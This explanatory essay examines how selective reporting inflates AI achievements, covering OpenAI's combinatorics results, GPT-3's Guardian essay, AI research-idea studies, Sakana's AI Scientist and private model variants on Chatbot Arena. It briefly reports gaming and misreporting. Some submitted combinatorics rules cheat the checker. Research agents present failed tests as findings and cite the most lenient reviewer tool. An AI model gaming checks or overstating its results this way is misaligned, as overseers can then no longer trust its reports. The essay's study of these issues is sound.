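
A problem set chosen by outsiders can provide what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. OpenAI took part in one such test while preparing its own announcements.

*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci et al., 2026) presents 29 open problems about counting. In many of them, a formula gives how many objects should get each value, and the task is to find a natural rule that assigns the values. In a simple solved case, the objects are the five staircase paths that cross a 3 × 3 grid from corner to corner without going below the diagonal. The formula requires one path to get the value 0, two to get 1, one to get 2 and one to get 3. A good rule is to count the whole squares between the path and the diagonal.

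One can also cheat by assigning the five values in any order, which reproduces the formula but explains nothing. The automatic checker limits the length of the submitted program, so that the program can't store a long list of answers, and tests it again with the objects shuffled. Some arbitrary rules still pass, so a language model then judges whether the rule is natural, and an expert should make the final decision. In a trial, the language model correctly classified all 102 test programs, half of which were disguised cheats, though these were simpler than the real problems.

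GPT-6 Astra, the public model, had two hours for each problem, and none of its proposals passed both the checker and the judge. Using internal models and their own software, OpenAI's researchers returned proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten genuine. At least four others involve some form of cheating. The rest include one that Cainelli and colleagues had yet to assess, a proposed solution to an important, decades-old problem.

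A company that announced these results before the review could have claimed to have solved 72% of the problems, but the reviewers accepted only 34%. Even the lower figure is far above the 9.3% from October. The problems probably suited the models better, since a program could test each proposed rule in minutes and a solution needed only a natural rule that matched all the available data, not a proof. The ten accepted solutions also include counterexamples to three conjectures, and counterexamples are often easier to check than to find.

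The comparison with the public model is of limited use because the paper gives no budget or number of attempts for OpenAI's runs, and Cainelli and colleagues state that nobody outside the company can reproduce them. The internal models may be much better, or they may have had many more tries. But mathematicians who did not work for OpenAI chose the problems and judged the answers, so it is clearer how many problems were tried to get the ten successes than it is for anything in the company's own announcements.

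### What the advisory group asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has nine members, including Hairer, Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but AGMAI says they set up an independent group instead and take no payment for the work.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the October release, draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then sets out what companies should disclose if they continue.

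| What the group asked for | What OpenAI released in October |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | No name, only "internal frontier model" |
| Prompts | Prompts for ten groups of results |
| Summary of the reasoning | Summaries for the same ten groups |
| Time taken and estimated cost of each result | An average for all results |
| Number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems posed, with no list of failures |
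| Lean proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |

Leech and colleagues found the prompts for ten results, but Engadget reported that OpenAI had not released any. AGMAI also wanted companies to explain how they chose the problems. According to Infobae's November article, several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If they are right, some of the 4,000 problems may be "open" only because nobody had posed them before.

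The word "comparable" in AGMAI's request matters because a number theorist can't tell from a total of 4,000 whether the model failed on 50 problems like hers or on 500. With a list of the failures, people in each field could work out a success rate for their own kind of problem, and they would have problems to try on the next model.

Google DeepMind accounted for the failures of Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems, which shows that a company can do better, at least with smaller projects. Other companies have disclosed other details. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and quotes one of its prompts, which asked for "genuinely hard findings". Such a total is most useful if it includes the searches that found nothing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*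 (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. Outsiders can at least try something similar with a public product and count their own failures.

### Disagreement over the October release

Sutherland mainly asks OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model could not solve, which he regards as a normal part of open science. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks the company should have started with the results that had Lean proofs, given how sceptical mathematicians are of AI. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) calls the release "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A summit of 32 mathematicians met at Harvard later that month, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) instead recommends lasting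 partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians.

Many of the admirers are mathematicians too, and they point to the strength of individual results. They were most excited by a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on one line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that keeps getting narrower. The model's 199-page paper excludes them wherever the real part is above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A researcher at Anthropic, which has no interest in promoting its rival, called the release the most significant moment in mathematical history.

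The admirers are right that 4,000 problems are far too few for luck to explain such a long proof. It is also one of the proofs with a Lean version. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check, so a mistranslation is unlikely.

But the theorem is a poor guide to what the model usually does. OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, so neither the three-hour average nor the claim of one agent and one prompt applies to it. Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more computing. They also question how original it is, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If the hard part was finding the right way to combine them, a large search may account for much of the result, but no one can tell how much unless OpenAI publishes the number of tries.

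## Ideas, papers and prose selected by people or models

A person or a model has to pick the best candidate when the output is an essay, a research idea or a paper about an experiment, because no program can confirm these the way Lean can confirm a theorem about the zeta function. The winner's curse therefore applies to whatever gets published.

### Eight essays by GPT-3

In September 2020, The Guardian ran an opinion piece by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to a note at the bottom, which Mind Matters (2020) quotes, GPT-3 had written eight essays, and the editors had taken the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in places. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the note contradicted the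 headline.

The opinion editor told Press Gazette that she wanted readers to see the range of GPT-3's styles, and that the piece was "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". Her description is more careful than the headline, but it may still overstate GPT-3's ability, because an essay assembled from the best parts of eight essays can be better than any one of them.

Suppose that each essay has eight paragraphs whose quality varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The paragraphs in the best of eight essays will average about 0.5 above the mean, because good and bad paragraphs in the same essay largely cancel out. If an editor instead picks the best of eight versions of each paragraph, the average is 1.4 above the mean. She is in effect choosing from 8^8, or nearly 17 million, possible essays, so selection can contribute up to 24 bits, compared with 3 for choosing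 a whole essay. The real advantage was probably smaller, because paragraphs from different essays don't fit together so neatly and a good essay tends to be good throughout.

Mind Matters argued that the article's most impressive part was its coherent narrative, which the editors had put together. The editors said they could have run any of the essays whole, and that the piece took less time to edit than many by human writers. Readers could have judged for themselves if the newspaper had printed all eight essays, but the opinion editor thought that would have been too much.

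### The curation coefficient

*Computational Creativity*, Colton and Wiggins's 2012 overview of research on creative software, gives a simple measure of this kind of selection called the curation coefficient. This is the share of a system's outputs that its makers would be willing to show other people. If a program writes 200 poems and its makers would show ten of them, its coefficient is 5%.

A program with a coefficient of 50% could also fill a ten-poem booklet, after writing only 20 poems. Someone who read both booklets might well think the programs were equally good. Printing the coefficient on each cover would correct that impression.

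The coefficient depends heavily on the makers' standards. Lenat rated about 130 of AM's 200 new concepts acceptable and about two dozen significant, so AM's coefficient was about 65% by the first standard and 12% by the second. GPT-3's was 100% by the Guardian editors' account, but eight essays are too few to establish that, since a system with a true coefficient of 70% would produce eight usable essays in a row about 6% of the time. The coefficient also doesn't measure how good the best outputs are, so a program that wrote one masterpiece and 199 bad poems would have a coefficient of 0.5%.

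### 4,000 research ideas per topic

Research ideas are harder to judge than poems in one respect, because an idea can read well and then fail when someone tries it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from experts on seven topics, all about better ways to prompt language models. The model is long out of date, but they documented how they selected the ideas unusually well.

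The model read abstracts of related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid repeating them, but it repeated them anyway. Software removed every idea that closely resembled an earlier one, which left about 200 per topic, or 5%. The number of distinct ideas had levelled off by the 4,000th, so generating more would have produced mostly duplicates. Having fewer distinct ideas reduces the gain from selecting the best one. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 4,000 independent ideas is on average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for the best of 200.

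The same model then ranked the remaining ideas in a tournament. In each round it compared pairs of ideas with similar scores and gave a point to the one it judged better. Si and colleagues had tested this method on 1,200 conference submissions about language models, where it picked an accepted paper over a rejected one 71% of the time. They tried one to six rounds and kept five, because five gave the widest gap in review scores between the top ten and bottom ten papers. An extra round should not normally make a ranking worse, but six rounds gave a narrower gap than five, so some of the advantage of five rounds was probably luck.

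Blind reviewers scored 49 ideas by human experts, 49 of the AI ideas that a model ranked highest, and 49 AI ideas that Si picked himself from the same pool. The model's ranking had also picked 17 of Si's choices. Before the review, another model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas picked by the model | AI ideas picked by a person |
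|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of AI ideas had a statistically significant advantage in novelty over the human ideas, but they had also been selected much more heavily. They were roughly the top 3.5% of the distinct AI ideas. Each expert submitted one idea, which 37 of the 49 had thought up on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The experiment therefore compared the model's best ideas, as far as anyone could identify them, with fairly ordinary human ones. That comparison is reasonable for someone who plans to generate thousands of ideas and keep a few, but it doesn't show that a typical AI idea was more novel than a typical human one.

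It is also doubtful that anyone could identify the best ideas. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed only 56% of the time on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's ranking agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to test whether they led to good research. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it, without learning whether it came from a person or an AI. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Other experts then scored the papers blind.

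| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but there were so few projects that these final differences could be due to chance.

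Selection can explain part of the fall. Before the experiments, the AI ideas in this study had an overall score of 5.38, compared with 4.83 for the 49 ideas picked by the model's ranking. If this difference of 0.55 came from lucky ratings or from reviewers preferring proposals that read well, it would disappear once reviewers saw results. The model's ranking may have favoured such proposals too, but it correlated so weakly with the reviewers' scores that picking the top 3.5% would have raised those scores by only about 0.2 points, on a rough estimate. Together, the two effects could account for 0.75 of the 1.35 points that the AI ideas lost beyond what the human ideas lost, or a little over half. A similar calculation for effectiveness gives about 40%. Both figures are probably too high, because the selected ideas may really have been somewhat better than the rest.

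The rest of the fall in scores must have other causes. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that an idea would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Afterwards they could see whether the method worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier. If reviewers overrate every AI proposal by the same amount, scores will fall after the experiments even when nobody has selected the proposals.

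The AI ideas were also less practical. Six of them called for human experts or native speakers to evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced these people with automatic scoring to save time and money. One called for a dataset that doesn't exist. But leaving out the six projects didn't change the conclusions, and reviewers thought the researchers had followed the AI and human ideas about equally closely.

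Some selection may also have happened during the study, because only 43 of the 66 people who started a project finished it. One person stopped because the idea was too vague. The others gave personal reasons, but people find personal reasons to quit more easily when a project is going badly.

The scores AI ideas received before the experiments hardly predicted the scores they received afterward. The correlation was −0.09 for overall scores and −0.32 for excitement. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to search by generating many ideas and keeping the best. With only 24 projects, these figures are very uncertain, and the true correlation for overall scores could be as high as 0.3. If it is close to zero, picking the highest-rated of 200 proposals is little better than picking one at random, and generating more proposals mainly gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

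### One accepted paper out of three

The AI Scientist-v2, a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, carries out research from the idea to the finished paper. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, above the threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand.

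Much of the selection took place before the reviewers read anything. The program proposed about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme, and the team then changed the prompt to encourage more practical ideas and got about 20 more. People chose three of the roughly 40 ideas, and the program carried out each one several times from different random seeds. People then read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. If there were five runs per idea, the three submissions came from 15 manuscripts, and the 37 rejected ideas could have produced another 185. Within each run, a language model also decided which experiments to develop further.

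Yamada and colleagues were open about this selection. They wanted to know whether the program could produce at least one paper that would pass peer review, "and not what fraction of the time it can do so". They compared themselves to a professor who decides which of her students' papers are ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but one paper chosen this way is not a good measure of the average student's work.

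The bar for acceptance was also fairly low. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada et al., 2026) gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, and The Brighter Side's *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* gives the main conference's as 32%. At a rate of 70%, at least one of three average submissions would be accepted 97% of the time. Even if each AI paper had only a 20% chance, at least one of the three would be accepted about half the time. The successful paper tested whether a neural network handles new combinations of familiar parts better if training penalises abrupt changes in its internal representations. The workshop also specialised in negative results, so the paper could report that this method did not work.

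Yamada and colleagues checked the successful paper more thoroughly than the reviewers had. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could seriously undermine the results. One caption described its graph incorrectly, and another graph didn't match the text. They also warned that the paper's unclear description could make readers think the penalty applied to a different part of the network. The reviewer who gave the highest score, 7, made this mistake. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper a borderline acceptance for the workshop, but judged that none of the three papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

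*Nature* published the 2026 paper in March of that year. According to an editorial reprinted by The Point, peer review had led the team to tone down its claims about automating the entire research process, because people had helped pick the most promising outputs. When Sakana AI announced the publication, it reminded readers that its system had produced "the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a rigorous human peer-review process". No person had edited that paper, so "fully AI-generated" fairly describes its text, but the phrase leaves out how the text was selected for submission.

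### What blind review can correct

Blind review prevents reviewers from marking a paper up or down because an AI system wrote it. It also provides a second opinion on the manuscripts the Sakana team chose, so the workshop's scores were largely free of the winner's curse from that choice. But singling out the paper that the reviewers liked best reintroduces the winner's curse, so another panel would probably have scored the accepted paper somewhat lower.

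This effect can be large because reviewers disagree so much. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, twice had two separate committees judge the same submissions. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. When half the variation in scores is error, only about half of a top-scoring paper's lead over the average reflects its quality.

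Blind review can't reveal the papers that a developer never submitted or the rejections it never mentioned. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. The Sakana team avoided this by reporting both rejections.

Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, without knowing who wrote them. Carl had varying amounts of human help. Three out of four is a fair estimate of Carl's success rate only if the company submitted everything Carl wrote or picked the four papers at random. First Proof's second batch does give a success rate, because the organisers ran the systems themselves.

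Reviewers also tend to miss faults that aren't visible on the page. In the workshop case, the Sakana team found the overlap between training and test data when it examined the code. And reviewers can't correct for tastes they share with the person who picked the submissions.

### Papers graded by people who had studied the same question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test in which nobody could pick the question, discard failed papers or rely on a hurried reviewer. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing time for experiments. An author of each original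 paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped the most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

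The graders knew an AI system had written the papers and had already worked out their own answers to the questions, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Automatic reviews of the drafts raised many of the same objections, which suggests the faults were real. But the agents' own review program never accepted a draft, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good paper. One outside review tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, which is a small case of selecting among judges.

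Two rejections are weak evidence of a low success rate. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and their median estimate was 30%. If that were right, two rejections in a row would still happen about half the time. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had a similar result. The agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. Nobody tested whether the best of ten papers, as picked by an expert, would have been acceptable.

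The rejections are consistent with the Sakana result. Sakana's program could choose its own questions, people picked the most promising ideas and manuscripts, and the workshop accepted most submissions. The agents had to answer a question someone else chose and meet the standard of a leading conference, and each produced only one final paper.

### Judging all of a model's ideas

Studying everything a model proposes avoids the problem of showcased examples. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall distribution of AI research ideas with that of ideas in published human papers. This removes selection from the AI side but not the human side, because published papers contain only the ideas that researchers chose to pursue, managed to carry out and got past reviewers. The comparison therefore disadvantages the model, unlike the 2024 experiment, which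 favored it. A fully matched test would also need the ideas that researchers abandoned, which few people write down.

A random sample takes less work to judge, but it has to be large enough. Si and colleagues' 2025 study printed eight randomly selected projects in full, five from AI ideas and three from human ones. In this sample, the overall scores after the experiments averaged 4.1 for both groups. Across all 43 projects, the averages were 3.4 for the AI ideas and 4.0 for the human ones. A reader of only the eight examples would have missed this difference. A sample of 50 AI ideas would typically have about a third of the sampling error of a sample of five.

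## Audits of leaderboards and published papers

Outsiders who can't draw a random sample of a system's outputs can still audit the published ones to work out how selectively they were chosen. Auditors can sometimes find traces of the unpublished attempts. Otherwise, they can check whether the published comparisons were fair, or look at how the published record changes when journals agree to publish a study whatever its result.

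### Tracing private models on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. If one model leads another by 50 points, voters should prefer it about 57% of the time. Companies can also test unreleased models there under code names before deciding which to release.

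*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, drew on records of about two million votes, but Arena had removed the private models from the data it released. The researchers therefore wrote a program that entered about 150 contests a day from January to March 2025 and asked the models, "Who are you?" Arena discards votes where a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings.

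The team traced 10 private models to Google, 7 to Amazon, and 27 to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. The paper places all 27 in a single month, although its records show two of them in February and others in March. A separate leaderboard for questions about images had another 16 from Meta. The attributions are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Several experimental systems run by Arena's own team answered that they were ChatGPT. The team could not identify another 14 private models.

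The team could count the private models but not see their final scores, so the audit shows that Meta had many chances to pick a high-scoring model, but not how much it gained by doing so. Meta's public entry also caused confusion because it was not the version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

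### How many points the choice is worth

The team estimated the benefit of choosing the best private model with a simulation, a formula and two small tests on the real leaderboard. The operators responded with their own simulation. The table gives the average gain from publishing the best variant instead of one picked at random. For the real tests, this gain is half the gap between the two scores.

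| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Team's simulation, variants of different quality | 20 | about 50 |
| Team's formula, identical variants | 50 | 17.7 |
| Operators' simulation, identical variants | 50 | about 11 |
| Real test, identical variants | 2 | 8.5 |
| Real test, different variants | 2 | 19 |

The paper's summary of findings also contains a claim that ten variants gain about 100 points. This can't be right if 20 variants gain 50 points, and the figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the operators had objected to a 100-point claim.

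The two sides disagree less about identical variants than they appear to. The team's formula, σ√(2 ln N), is the upper limit that Russo and Zou proved, and the average inflation is lower. With 3,000 votes per model, the standard error σ is about 6.3 points, and the best of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high, which is not far from the operators' 11.

In the real test of identical models, two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still gain four places from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlapped slightly, so some of this gap may be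 luck.

The main disagreement is about variants that really differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the operators' side, argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that only the part of the gain due to luck is bias. On a rough estimate, if each variant had received 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points in the team's simulation, and the rest would reflect a real preference among voters.

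But a company that tests 20 variants can still overtake a company that tests only one, even if the second company's models are better on average. Voters also have their own tastes, and a variant that suits them may be no better at anything else. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of this data in the training mixture from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the prompts came from a fixed set of 500 and that a language model had judged the answers, so the experiment does not show how much the model would gain on the live leaderboard.

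### The rules now in force

Arena also rejected the accusation of favouritism. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It had first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. That response disappointed Willison, because a company can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

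Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. By September 2025, the site, then called LMArena, applied a similar mark to every model tested anonymously before release, but its rules required only "enough" new votes. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* added a way for companies to get a score by offering a model on the site shortly before its general release. Companies must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release, which addresses the kind of confusion Llama 4 caused.

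Arena's most recent rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw models during testing. They don't set a fixed limit on the number of variants or require anyone to publish the scores of rejected ones. The Cohere-led team had asked for both measures and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

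New votes gradually remove the luck from the winner's score. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 from before the release, 60% of the bias remains, so an 11-point bias would fall to about 7 points. If Arena counts only the new votes, the bias disappears at once. Readers still don't learn how many variants the company tested in either case.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Auditors who can't count the hidden variants can instead work out how many it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) describes a method for doing this on leaderboards that give every model the same questions. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. Choosing the best of 27 variants gains nothing if they all give the same answers, but if their scores vary independently, the best is likely to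 be a lucky one. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

An audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one model. Half of the leads were no more than 0.17 standard errors. Most of the rankings between neighbours were therefore unreliable even without accounting for selection.

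Selection matters for the few larger leads. The top model on the first version of the leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. Under Yang and Chen's two main assumptions about similarity, this lead would remain significant with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on the second version would remain significant even with 27. These figures are not estimates of how many variants anyone tested, and the method doesn't cover developers who use feedback from the leaderboard to build new variants. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores.

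### Weak baselines in research on fluids

Published papers are harder to audit than leaderboards because an abandoned project may leave no public trace. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid motion faster than standard numerical methods. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that the review covered 82 articles, 93% of which claimed to beat the standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of these 76 claims (79%) relied on a weak baseline.

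A baseline is weak if it makes the new method look better than a fair comparison would. For example, a neural network might seem a hundred times faster than a standard solver because the researchers ran the solver at a needlessly high accuracy. The remedy is similar to using equal-budget baselines for discovery systems. A comparison with a weak baseline can't establish that the new method is better, but it doesn't prove that the method is worse either.

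McGreivy and Hakim treated unpublished failures as a separate problem from weak baselines. Auditors can identify a weak baseline by examining the comparison in an article, but they have to infer missing results from the pattern of published ones. McGreivy and Hakim found evidence of both outcome reporting bias, where researchers leave unfavourable results out of an article, and publication bias, where they don't publish the study at all. According to Lee's summary, McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were rare because researchers almost never published them, not because machine learning almost always won.

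The distinction matters because either problem could produce the 93%. Suppose machine learning wins half of all comparisons and researchers publish every win. If they also publish about one loss in 13, wins will make up 93% of the articles. If weak baselines raise the share of apparent wins to 80%, publishing three losses in ten gives the same result. Requiring strong baselines would reduce the false wins, but it might also give researchers more losses to leave unpublished.

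### Guaranteed publication in psychology

Registered reports remove the incentive to hide failures, because the journal assesses the question and the method and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the result. Lee cites a 2021 comparison by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports.

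If 44% were the true rate for both groups and unpublished failures explained the whole difference, researchers would have published only about one negative result in 30. But researchers can also turn a negative result into a positive one by trying different analyses. They also choose whether to submit a registered report, so they may use the format for riskier hypotheses. Lee calls the comparison a controlled test, which is too strong unless the studies were randomly assigned to the two formats.

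The size of the distortion depends on how often attempts succeed, so the true success rate of AI systems is not always a little under half of what the public record suggests. Someone who heard only about the successes could overestimate the success rate by a factor of more than 30 on FrontierMath Erdős, where it was 3%, and by a factor of just over two on the sequence conjectures, where it was 44%.

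A psychology experiment takes people weeks or months, so a published success in psychology can have far fewer failures behind it than one from an AI system. Each unpublished failure makes the published psychology results less credible, because a positive result can arise by chance, but it doesn't make a proof checked in Lean less credible. The comparison with psychology is therefore more relevant to benchmark scores and experimental papers than to such proofs.

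### Open problems in mathematics papers

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as helping to construct a proof. The share of such papers rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. The 1,712 papers contained 717 records of named open problems.

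| Status according to the authors | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, conjecture true | 329 | 46% |
| Resolved, conjecture false | 181 | 25% |
| Partly resolved | 93 | 13% |
| Still open | 103 | 14% |
| Unclear | 11 | 2% |

The 71% of records marked as resolved probably overstates how often AI succeeds on open problems. At a 3% success rate, 510 resolved problems would come with about 16,500 failures. Even at 44%, they would come with about 650, more than six times the number of records marked as still open. The comparison is crude, since mathematicians choose their own problems and can work on them for months with AI's help, but unreported failures probably explain much of the gap.

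Even the 103 open records are not a count of failed attempts, because an author may use AI to prove one theorem and then mention a related conjecture that nobody tried to solve, or pose a new one. At least 36 of the 717 records concern problems first proposed in 2026. Published papers can also omit failures. A mathematician who tries a chatbot without success and then proves the theorem herself may see no reason to mention the chatbot, and her paper would not count as AI-assisted.

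The number of successes is also doubtful. A language model assigned the labels from the authors' own descriptions, and the manual check was unfinished when the survey came out. The list of resolved problems includes the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem and the Grothendieck vanishing theorem, which mathematicians proved decades ago, so those papers presumably give new or formal proofs. The list also has two entries for disproofs of the sum-product conjecture, so it has more entries than distinct problems.

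### The proposal to publish failures

Lee argues that researchers once had a good reason to leave failures unpublished, because finding a record of someone else's failed attempt could take more effort than repeating it. Language models can now search such records quickly. They could also learn from them, since a model trained mostly on published successes may overestimate how often experiments work. Lee cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions, but does not test the broader proposal.

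Lee sorts failures into three types: failures caused by a faulty method, negative results from sound experiments, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Most failed attempts at a proof belong to the last type, because the conjecture may be false, the model too weak or the budget too small. A faulty method is worth describing if others are likely to repeat the mistake. Aletheia's 50 correct answers to unintended versions of Erdős problems are a good example, since researchers who know about them can check the wording first.

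To calculate a success rate, a reader needs a record of the exact problem, the model version, the prompt, the budget, the number of attempts and the method of checking. A company already has most of this in its logs, and AGMAI asked companies to disclose some of it. A mathematician working on the problem would also want to know which approaches the model tried and where each one failed. Providing that takes far more work. An expert who spent one hour on each of the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result in OpenAI's October release would need about two working years.

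Writing a full paper about every failure would also burden reviewers. Lee notes that submissions to ICLR rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and therefore wants each field to set standards for which failures deserve publication. Such standards would keep out much of the clutter, but the most instructive failures are also a selected sample, so nobody could calculate a success rate from them. It would be better to publish a complete list with one line per attempt, and longer accounts of the few failures that could help someone else.

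Lee acknowledges that the proposal does not solve the problems of extra work, intellectual property and competition. Researchers would have little reason to take part unless hiring and promotion committees gave them credit for it. Companies have another reason to hesitate, because a list of the problems their model failed to solve would show rivals where to try next.
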